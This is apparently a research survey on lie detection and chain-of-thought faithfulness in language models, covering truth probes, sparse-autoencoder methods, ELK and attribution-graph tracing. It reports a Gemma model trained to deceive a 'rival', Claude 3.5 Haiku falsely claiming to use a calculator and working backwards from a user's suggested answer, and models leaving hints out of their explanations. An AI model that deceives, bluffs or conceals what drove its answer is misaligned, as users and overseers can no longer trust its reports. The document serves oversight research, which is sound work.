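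AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived the rival on every trial tested. The true bit could still be read from the final layer, where a probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, which alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

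The Hypocrisy Gap has a similar ambiguity because it learns its truth direction only from neutral prompts. If the model answers those prompts correctly, it is about to reply "yes" to exactly the true claims. T could then measure the upcoming "yes" instead of whether the claim is true.

Good performance on honest answers doesn't rule this out. In another experiment, Jayabahu applied two probes to Llama 3.1 8B. The probes differed only in the system prompt they were trained on. Both classified the ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

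The game is much simpler than a real check. The prompt states the bit, so a probe may just be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the model deceived the rival only part of the time in this version. The remedy also needs known examples of deception, and a checker may have none for a model that nobody has caught lying.

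### Using the right answer to find hidden knowledge

Researchers can reduce the differences in wording by training a model to be wrong on cue. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduces models that make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, so the prompts for honest and wrong answers are nearly identical. Simple probes could recover the right answer even with "Bob" in the prompt, and even for problems harder than those in the probes' training data. The probes again worked best in the middle layers.

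Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, used these models as one of three benchmarks for a method based on sparse autoencoders. It has three stages:

1. Locate. Find the features that differ most between a prompt containing the correct answer and prompts containing wrong ones. Choose the layer where copying in the activation from the correct-answer prompt most increases the probability of the correct answer.
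2. Verify. Push the activation a small distance ε in each direction along a feature's decoder vector v, and keep the feature if this score exceeds 0.15:

   score = [P(correct answer, with +εv) − P(correct answer, with −εv)] / 2ε

3. Elicit. Steer the model along a weighted sum of the remaining features and record its new answer.

Suppose pushing a feature by 0.1 in one direction gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.26, and pushing it by 0.1 in the other direction gives 0.20. The score is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.2 = 0.3, so Park and colleagues would count the feature as genuine knowledge.

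The paper reports that the method finds hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. In the six main comparisons, the steered models gave the correct answer 83% of the time on average, against 74% for an earlier method called contrast-consistent search. The averages in the paper's summary, 84.7% and 78.5%, don't match its table.

A bigger problem is that the researchers supply the correct answer to each question in the first two stages and also tune the steering strength on questions with known answers. Steering a model toward "Canberra" until it says "Canberra" doesn't show that it knew Australia's capital. Features that make "Sydney" more likely would pass the same test if the researchers had entered "Sydney" as the correct answer. The method also can't check a statement when the person using it doesn't know the truth. To find out how much of the result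 comes from the model's own knowledge, researchers could run the whole procedure with a wrong answer as the target and count how often the model gives it.

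## When an internal truth signal counts as a belief

A probe can read the truth from a model's activations without reading what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, training rewards a probe for using anything in the activations that helps it classify claims, whether or not the model uses that information in the same way. So a probe's output alone can't show that a false statement was a lie.

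### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can see whether someone would rather have a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, but a model can't receive the dollar. Their examples mostly involve probes, but a checker could apply the same standards to sparse features.

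Accuracy means that the signal classifies claims correctly where the model should know the answer. To test a sparse autoencoder feature, a checker could collect facts that the model always gets right in a neutral context and pair each with a false version. The feature should be stronger on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" than on the same sentence about Sydney, and the same should hold for hundreds of other pairs. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But the test only works with settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth.

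Coherence means that readings for related claims are consistent with each other and don't change when someone rewords a claim. Suppose a classifier trained on autoencoder features gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.4. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. A checker can run this test without knowing whether the claim is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

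Uniformity requires the same way of reading the signal to work across subjects. A checker could choose features using claims about cities, then test them unchanged on claims about chemical elements. If high strength meant "true" for cities and "false" for elements, the features would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard because the aim is to read beliefs on subjects where nobody has the answers. They also expect better tools, including sparse autoencoders, to change what uniformity looks like. A fixed rule that uses one feature to identify the type of claim and another to read its truth might qualify, even if no single direction works everywhere.

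The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the signal as it would on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, it is raining and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the signal. With transcoders, a checker could look in an attribution graph for a path from the truth-related feature to the word "umbrella", then suppress the feature to test that path. Che and Li's results on entity features suggest keeping such changes within the feature's natural range.

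The umbrella question is a better test than asking the model whether a sentence is true. If steering changes a verdict from "true" to "false", the direction may only control which of those words the model outputs. The answer to the umbrella question is a recommendation, which depends on the fact without stating it. A checker still needs some idea of the model's goal, because true beliefs are also useful for deceiving people.

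Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. The question is difficult because a reversed truth signal, like the one in the chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues studied, could reflect either a change of belief or role-play.

### Probes that fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested one of the simplest forms of coherence. Using a method from earlier work, they trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model with true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did well on scientific facts, which weren't among the training subjects. The researchers then negated some of those facts, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

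| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The right-hand column shows results for probes that were also trained on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still did only slightly better than guessing.

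Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. The probes weren't simply ignoring the word "not", because a probe that did so would classify every negated statement the same way as the original and be right less than 20% of the time.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

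a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and type, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both types. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

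A probe trained only on plain statements can't tell these directions apart, so it learns something like their sum, t_G + t_P. In negated statements, though, being true shifts the activation by t_G − t_P. The probe's score for that shift is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the directions are equally long, this is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the score is negative and the probe tends to get them backwards, which might explain the accuracies below 50% in Levinstein and Herrmann's test.

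Training on both plain and negated statements makes it possible to isolate t_G. On the chat version of Llama 3 8B, a classifier built on this direction was 94% accurate on both types of statement about new topics. Logistic regression trained on the same mix did equally well, so the main improvement came from including negations. The classifier did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75% against 70%) and on lies in role-play scenarios (95% against 79%), though the role-play result rests on 104 replies that Bürger sorted by hand. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with a hidden termite problem. The prompt states that the house has termites, so the classifier could be detecting a conflict with the prompt rather than with the model's stored knowledge.

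The general direction meets the accuracy standard and the part of the coherence standard that concerns negation, but uniformity is more doubtful. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual claims and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Their performance also varies with task difficulty, and merely instructing the model to judge correctness changes how well a probe generalizes to other data. A sparse truth feature found at one layer with one prompt could have the same limits.

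### Searching for knowledge without labels

Labelled training data limits a probe to questions people can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tries to avoid this by using coherence alone. Its method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe minimises

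L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The other stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a detector for any yes-or-no property of the questions can bring this loss to zero. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains the word "banana" and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the other is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a detector.

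In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, training often did find such properties. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion.

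Another experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes were trained with contrast-consistent search and differed only in their random starting values. Almost half predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the rest predicted the right ones.

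Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with plain statements and their negations. At the last layer, their probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one. Its loss was very low, but it was right only 55% of the time because it had mostly learned to recognise negation. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by coherence alone would carry the same risk.

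### What else the signal could track

Even a signal that passes all the tests on settled facts may track something other than belief. Each of the main alternatives calls for a different test case:

| The signal may track | A case that separates this from belief |
|---|---|
| What people commonly say | A popular misconception that the model reliably corrects |
| What the speaker in the prompt holds | A conspiracy theorist answering factual questions |
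| What a human judge would accept | Something the model can work out but the judge can't see |
| What the model is about to output | A false answer given under instruction |

Errors in the training labels make a probe especially likely to track popular opinion instead of what the model knows. One dataset that Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true. If the label follows popular opinion, a probe that tracks popular opinion scores better than one that tracks what the model knows.

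Farquhar and colleagues also argue that a model can predict internet text better if it represents the views of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Those views can be as coherent as the model's own, so more coherence tests wouldn't rule them out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. This comparison is harder because a probe can't succeed just by recognising the character.

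The problem of the human judge comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. In its thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose predicted video looks best. In some of these videos the diamond looks safe only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

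Suppose engineers train a second network, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A direct translator reports what the AI's internal state represents. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no reliable labels for such cases. If people mislabeled any cases because the video fooled them, the human simulator would fit the data better than the direct translator.

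Christiano and colleagues' Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator could ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the scenarios a person would consider compatible with the video, then answers as if that scenario were real. Its answers vary with the internal state but still don't report the tampering.

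A truth probe has the same weakness as the reporter, because people supply its labels too. Sparse features might help a little, since researchers train the autoencoder without human labels. A checker could then look for a feature that responds to camera tampering. But someone still has to recognise the feature, normally from examples of tampering that people can detect.

The model's upcoming output is a problem even with simple facts, as Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals showed.

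### Disagreements that come from uncertainty

Probes are often slightly more reliable than a model's answers. A 2023 comparison across several models and datasets found that the two disagreed mostly when either the probe or the answer was uncertain. In many cases the probe did better because it was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often it was right. Some researchers have compared the gap to human deception, but these results suggest that it comes largely from uncertainty and differences in calibration.

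For example, a model asked for Australia's capital might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.51 and "Canberra" 0.49, while a probe gives Canberra 0.55. The model answers "Sydney" and the probe disagrees, but both confidence levels are low. If the model gave "Sydney" 0.95 and the probe gave Canberra 0.95, concealment would be a more plausible explanation. A checker should therefore consider both confidence levels before treating a disagreement as a possible lie.

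Uncertainty may also explain some cases in which a model gives way to a user. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi, 2026) measured how readily four models moved toward evidence that conflicted with their earlier answers on 12 health claims. The models barely moved on clearly false claims. In the two open-weight models, differences in how readily they moved were associated with measures of internal uncertainty. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that some models change a weakly held answer when a user objects, rather than hiding a firm one.

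### Changing the belief but not the words

Most tests of lie detectors compare true statements with false ones, so the wording changes along with whether the model believes what it says. A better experiment would compare two versions of a model that give the same false answer to the same question, where only one version believes it. The topic, wording and upcoming output would be identical, so a signal that tracks any of these should be equally strong in both versions. A signal of conflict between belief and statement should be strong only in the version that doesn't believe the answer.

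A pilot experiment from August 2026 attempted something close to this with the J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces. The J-lens estimates which words an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to the activation affect the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The reading for an activation h is

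lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

where W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The J-space consists of activations that a few of these word directions can build. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which is evidence that the model uses the J-space for more than choosing its next word.

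The pilot used an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and assumed that its developers had trained it to follow guidelines on politically sensitive subjects. It defined a conflict score, C, as the strength of a relevant word in the J-space when the model's answer doesn't contain that word. The pilot paired each of 95 sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign country, with a harmless one, such as the same question about Iceland. C separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97 for proper nouns, but only 0.55 for all types of word together. Questions about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines produced 89% of the signal, so C was mostly detecting the topic.

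The next step was to train a copy of the model on 17,439 answers that followed the guidelines. If the training made the model believe what it had only been saying, the conflict should disappear and C should fall. Instead, C rose to 130% of its original level on words related to the guidelines and to 115% on unrelated words. The share of answers that followed the guidelines rose from 68% to 93.5%.

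This counts against using C as a lie detector, but the evidence is limited. The pilot covered one model and one broad topic, with one training run for each condition and about $14 of computing. Nobody checked whether the model's belief had changed, and the model may only have learned to repeat the approved answers. On an internal scale from "province" to "independent state", its representation of Taiwan even moved slightly toward independence, although the training text asserted the opposite. The training may also have changed how the model turns activations into words, which would make the J-lens readings harder to compare.

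A proper test needs evidence of the model's belief that doesn't come from the signal being tested. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs appear in their reasoning traces and affect their behaviour on new tasks. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were simply prompted to lie. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), earlier model organisms often lack verified beliefs of this kind, which makes it hard to interpret a detector's success or failure on them.

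The same design would work for sparse features. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and another to say so while still believing that the capital is Canberra. To confirm the difference, they could ask each copy to plan a visit to the Australian parliament. If the first copy plans a trip to Sydney and the second plans one to Canberra, the researchers can compare the two copies' truth features on the sentence "Sydney is Australia's capital."

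### Whether a signal the model uses is enough

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. It may contain knowledge the way an encyclopedia does, but nobody takes it literally when someone says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda. On this view, a truth direction is information stored in a system that makes no judgements.

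Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses what training rewards with how a system achieves it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, and humans came to track the truth on many subjects because doing so helped. A model might likewise learn to distinguish true claims from false ones because this helps it predict text. Whether any particular model does so is an empirical question.

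The opposite view is that a signal counts as a belief if the model demonstrably uses it to distinguish truth from falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues take a practical position close to this one. They set aside the debate about whether models believe things because they want to access whatever in the weights makes a model's predictions consistently successful.

However, a signal the model uses isn't necessarily its own belief. A model writing dialogue for a flat-earther presumably uses some representation of that character's views, and steering that representation would change the dialogue. To count as the model's own belief, a signal should keep its meaning when the speaker changes. It should also affect decisions that depend on the fact it represents but don't mention it, such as whether to take an umbrella when it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask for use together with the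 other standards. A model may also have no single point of view behind its characters, in which case no signal would count as its belief.

Someone who holds the deflationary view could still rely on a signal that passed, because it would help predict what the model will do. If the signal marked Canberra as Australia's capital while the model told a user it was Sydney, they could agree that the model was misreporting information it uses elsewhere. They would only deny that it was lying, since a system without beliefs can't say something it believes to be false.

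## Tracing whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A model can give the right answer and a false account of how it reached it. A signal of whether the answer is true can't detect this, because the account is a claim about the model's own computation. Attribution graphs are better suited to checking the account, since they map which features led to an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, and compared some of them with Haiku's explanations.

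### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph for this answer has two main paths, which run in parallel:

- Size. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- Last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in an addition table. It is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and it promotes sums ending in 5.

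Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so combining the paths gives the right answer without carrying a digit.

In companion experiments on the same sum, researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. Haiku then answered 98, which keeps the original tens digit but ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, Haiku answered 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic, so this account of the circuit is incomplete.

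The addition-table feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year of publication. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the volume's year ends in 5. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

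When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before. They propose that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

Haiku's account of how it adds is probably false. It would be a lie only if Haiku represented how it really adds and claimed something else, and the graph contains no evidence of such a representation.

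A probe alone could have made the model's account of carrying the one look true. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that simple probes could read the carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then took 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries in one column and copied activations from one problem to the other. If the model used the carry, this should have changed one digit of its answer in a predictable way, but it never did. A method that learned which part of the activation to copy produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases. The interventions may have missed the right place, but being able to read a carry from the activations does not show that the model used it.

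### What counts as a mismatch

If a graph lacks a step that the explanation claims, that alone is fairly weak evidence against the explanation. The step could be hidden in an error node or in the frozen attention patterns, or the cross-layer transcoder could have skipped it. The case against Haiku's account of carrying is stronger because the graph also shows another way of getting 95, which interventions partly confirm.

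A graph can also contain a cause that the explanation leaves out. If changing that cause changes the answer, the explanation is at least incomplete. But every explanation leaves out most of what a model computes. An omission is misleading when knowing the omitted cause would change how much a reader trusts the answer, for example if the model took its answer from the user.

Several mechanisms can also contribute to the same answer. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. If Haiku explained that it had first identified the state, the explanation would be true but would omit this direct path. To test the path through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and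 activated features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

That is more convincing than making the model stop saying "Austin", which almost any large disturbance might do. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) formally requires that each intervention be designed to change the answer to a known target.

The order of the reasoning and the answer also matters. Haiku had already answered 95 when it gave its explanation, so the explanation can't have contributed. Reasoning written before the answer becomes part of the model's input and may affect what follows. Dalton tested this by blocking attention to individual statements in Olmo's written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, blocking statements about carries changed the model's later predictions more than blocking random statements did. So a written carry can influence the answer, even though attempts to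 change the internal carry failed.

Deleting a written step gives less information about the internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes a case in which researchers removed "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. The model evidently didn't need the written sentence, but it may have used the same fact internally, in which case the sentence described its reasoning fairly.

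### A cosine that Haiku can't calculate

Lindsey and colleagues also studied the reasoning that Haiku writes before its final answer, using one calculation it can do and one it can't. For the first, √0.64, the graph shows that Haiku gets its answer by computing √64. To test this, the researchers varied the answer that a user suggested. Haiku always computed √64 as 8 and reached the correct result, though its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about its work.

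The hard calculation was cos(23423). When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, Haiku claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that Haiku was bluffing, meaning it gave an answer without regard for whether it was true.

That conclusion depends on something being absent from the graph, and the graph is incomplete. They note that Haiku could have made an informed guess, since the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those values make up only a tenth of the range. The text alone shows that the claim about the calculator is false.

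In the third case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer exactly 4. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 feed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote an output beginning with 8. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8, but presented it as a step toward that answer.

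The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They suppressed each group of features in the circuit. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. Suppressing the features that promote 8 made responses beginning with that digit less likely.
- They changed the user's suggested answer. Haiku consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new suggestion.

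Changing the hint gives stronger evidence than the graph that the hint determined the result, and anyone with access to the chat could do it. The graph adds the route from the hint to the false step. That step would be hard to detect by checking the number itself, because cos(23423) is about 0.755 in radians, which is close to 0.8.

The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because the method doesn't trace what causes the model to attend to the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy may be involved. They also chose artificial problems and had a good idea of what they would find, so the experiment was much easier than auditing a model for unknown causes.

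### Explanations that leave out a hint

Other models' explanations also commonly omit hints. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, the added sentence raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked to explain their answers, three of four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

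Models trained to reason may mention hints more often than other models, though still not reliably. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 7%.

These figures show that the explanations are incomplete. To decide whether a model is concealing something, a checker would also need to know whether information about the hint affects the computation that produces the explanation. If it doesn't, the model may be making up a plausible reason for an answer it has already given.

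Eftekharizadeh looked for such an effect and found that an intervention can easily appear to reveal one. In one model, a direction in the activations almost perfectly predicted which option the expert had endorsed, and changing the activations along it affected the explanation more than changing them along a random direction did. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction the same way but with scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about the hint. Changing the activations along this direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

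None of the methods passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed one test, but the interventions compared in it changed the model's activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh therefore leaves open whether the explanations draw on the hint. A scrambled-label control would be useful for sparse features too.

### Swapping features between runs

Another approach is to compare a model's features with and without written reasoning. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, does this for two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The prompt contains either three examples with step-by-step solutions followed by the problem, or only the problem.

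They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each condition, on activations from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt. Then they copied the strengths of selected features from the run with worked examples into the run without them, decoded the result and let the model continue. They measured

Δ log P = log P(correct answer, after the swap) − log P(correct answer, before)

In Pythia-2.8B, the swap consistently made the correct answer more likely. With the larger dictionary, swapping two features raised that answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, about a 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithms are natural. In Pythia-70M, the swap had no reliable benefit and often made the correct answer less likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

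Their experiment doesn't test faithfulness in the sense of whether a stated step produced the answer, because they read the features at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The swap may transfer something useful from the worked examples, such as the kind of answer expected, but it can't confirm or refute a particular explanation. The null result for Pythia-70M is also hard to interpret, because a model that small may be unable to solve the problems with or without examples.

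Copying random features often worked better than copying those whose strengths differed most between the two conditions. Chen and colleagues think this is because useful information is spread across many moderately active features. But separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, so feature 17 in one needn't correspond to feature 17 in the other. If the researchers matched features by number, they may have changed the activations in ways unrelated to the reasoning. Copying features from a different problem would help test this. If the correct answer became just as likely, the gain would have little to do with reasoning about the original problem.

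Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid the numbering problem by using one autoencoder for both runs. They studied five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. For each question, they recorded the features active at the answer position when the model answered directly and when it answered after writing its reasoning. They then removed the features common to both from the direct run:

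r′ = r − Σ aⱼdⱼ

Δp = P(answer, given r) − P(answer, given r′)

Here r is the activation, aⱼ and dⱼ are the strength and direction of shared feature j, and Δp is the resulting drop in the answer's probability. Removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run.

The amount of overlap barely predicted this effect. When the two runs' features were more alike than usual, the effect was above the median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So finding the same features in both runs is poor evidence that those features matter to the answer.

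Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, which seems too generous. They included only questions on which the model gave the same answer in both runs, so the shared features at the answer position could include ones that simply promote that answer. If Haiku answered "4" both directly and after its reasoning about the cosine, removing a feature that promotes "4" would make that answer less likely in both runs. Δp would be large even though the reasoning misrepresented where the 4 came from.

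### Classifying reasoning by its graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to use a classifier instead of manual inspection. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They summarised each graph with statistics such as its density, the number of active features and how strongly those features influence the output. The classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong.

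| Task | AUROC of the graph classifier | AUROC of the best baseline | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored only 0.57 on GSM8K. Training on all three tasks restored most of its performance.

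In one case, the graph also helped correct an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. Zhao and colleagues found a multiplication feature that was unusually active in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

This method detects incorrect steps, which is different from detecting unfaithful ones. The premature multiplication was a mistake, but it may have been an accurate record of what the model was doing. Haiku's account of carrying the one contains no arithmetic errors, so a perfect error detector would not flag it. The distinction is easy to lose in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which uses graphs to separate "faithful" from "unfaithful" answers but compares the unfaithful answers with correct ones.

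Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) test faithfulness directly in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. For each sentence of reasoning, they pick a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. They trace a small graph from these tokens and compress it into a vector. They then average the model's activations over the sentence to get a second vector, which represents the sentence's content. Their detector compares the two sequences of vectors and labels the reasoning unfaithful if they differ too much.

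On four datasets with human labels, its accuracy was between 69% and 78%. A language model that judged the reasoning by reading the text was right between 53% and 74% of the time. The classifier from Zhao and colleagues ran out of memory on two of the datasets. Tracing only selected tokens reduced peak memory by about half.

Annotators assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seems to justify a conclusion already reached, but they didn't establish what caused each answer. The detector may therefore be learning which explanations people find suspicious, and it could miss a convincing explanation that leaves out the answer's real cause. A better test would use answers with a planted cause, such as Eftekharizadeh's expert, and check whether the detector identifies the explanations that omit it.

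### How often tracing works and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples show that Haiku can work backwards from a hint, but they don't show how often it does.

A trained analyst can spot the main mechanism in a successful graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours. Testing that understanding takes longer. Anthropic has estimated a few hours in total for prompts of only tens of words, while the reasoning of current models can run to thousands of words. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) agrees that circuit tracing can distinguish real computation from rationalisation, but uses a less detailed method to study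 more examples.

The result also depends on the analyst's choices. The diagrams of Haiku's reasoning group many features under labels such as "divide by 5", and the researchers call the diagrams subjective simplifications. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Another analyst could still have grouped the features differently and reached a different explanation of the reasoning.

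Other groups can at least check the method on open models. Lindsey and colleagues describe replications and extensions in the joint post on circuit analysis. Goodfire, one of the organisations behind the post, applied cross-layer transcoders to the date-range task that Dunefsky and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. Goodfire again found interpretable structure, but also hints that different sparse models may split the same mechanism into different parts.

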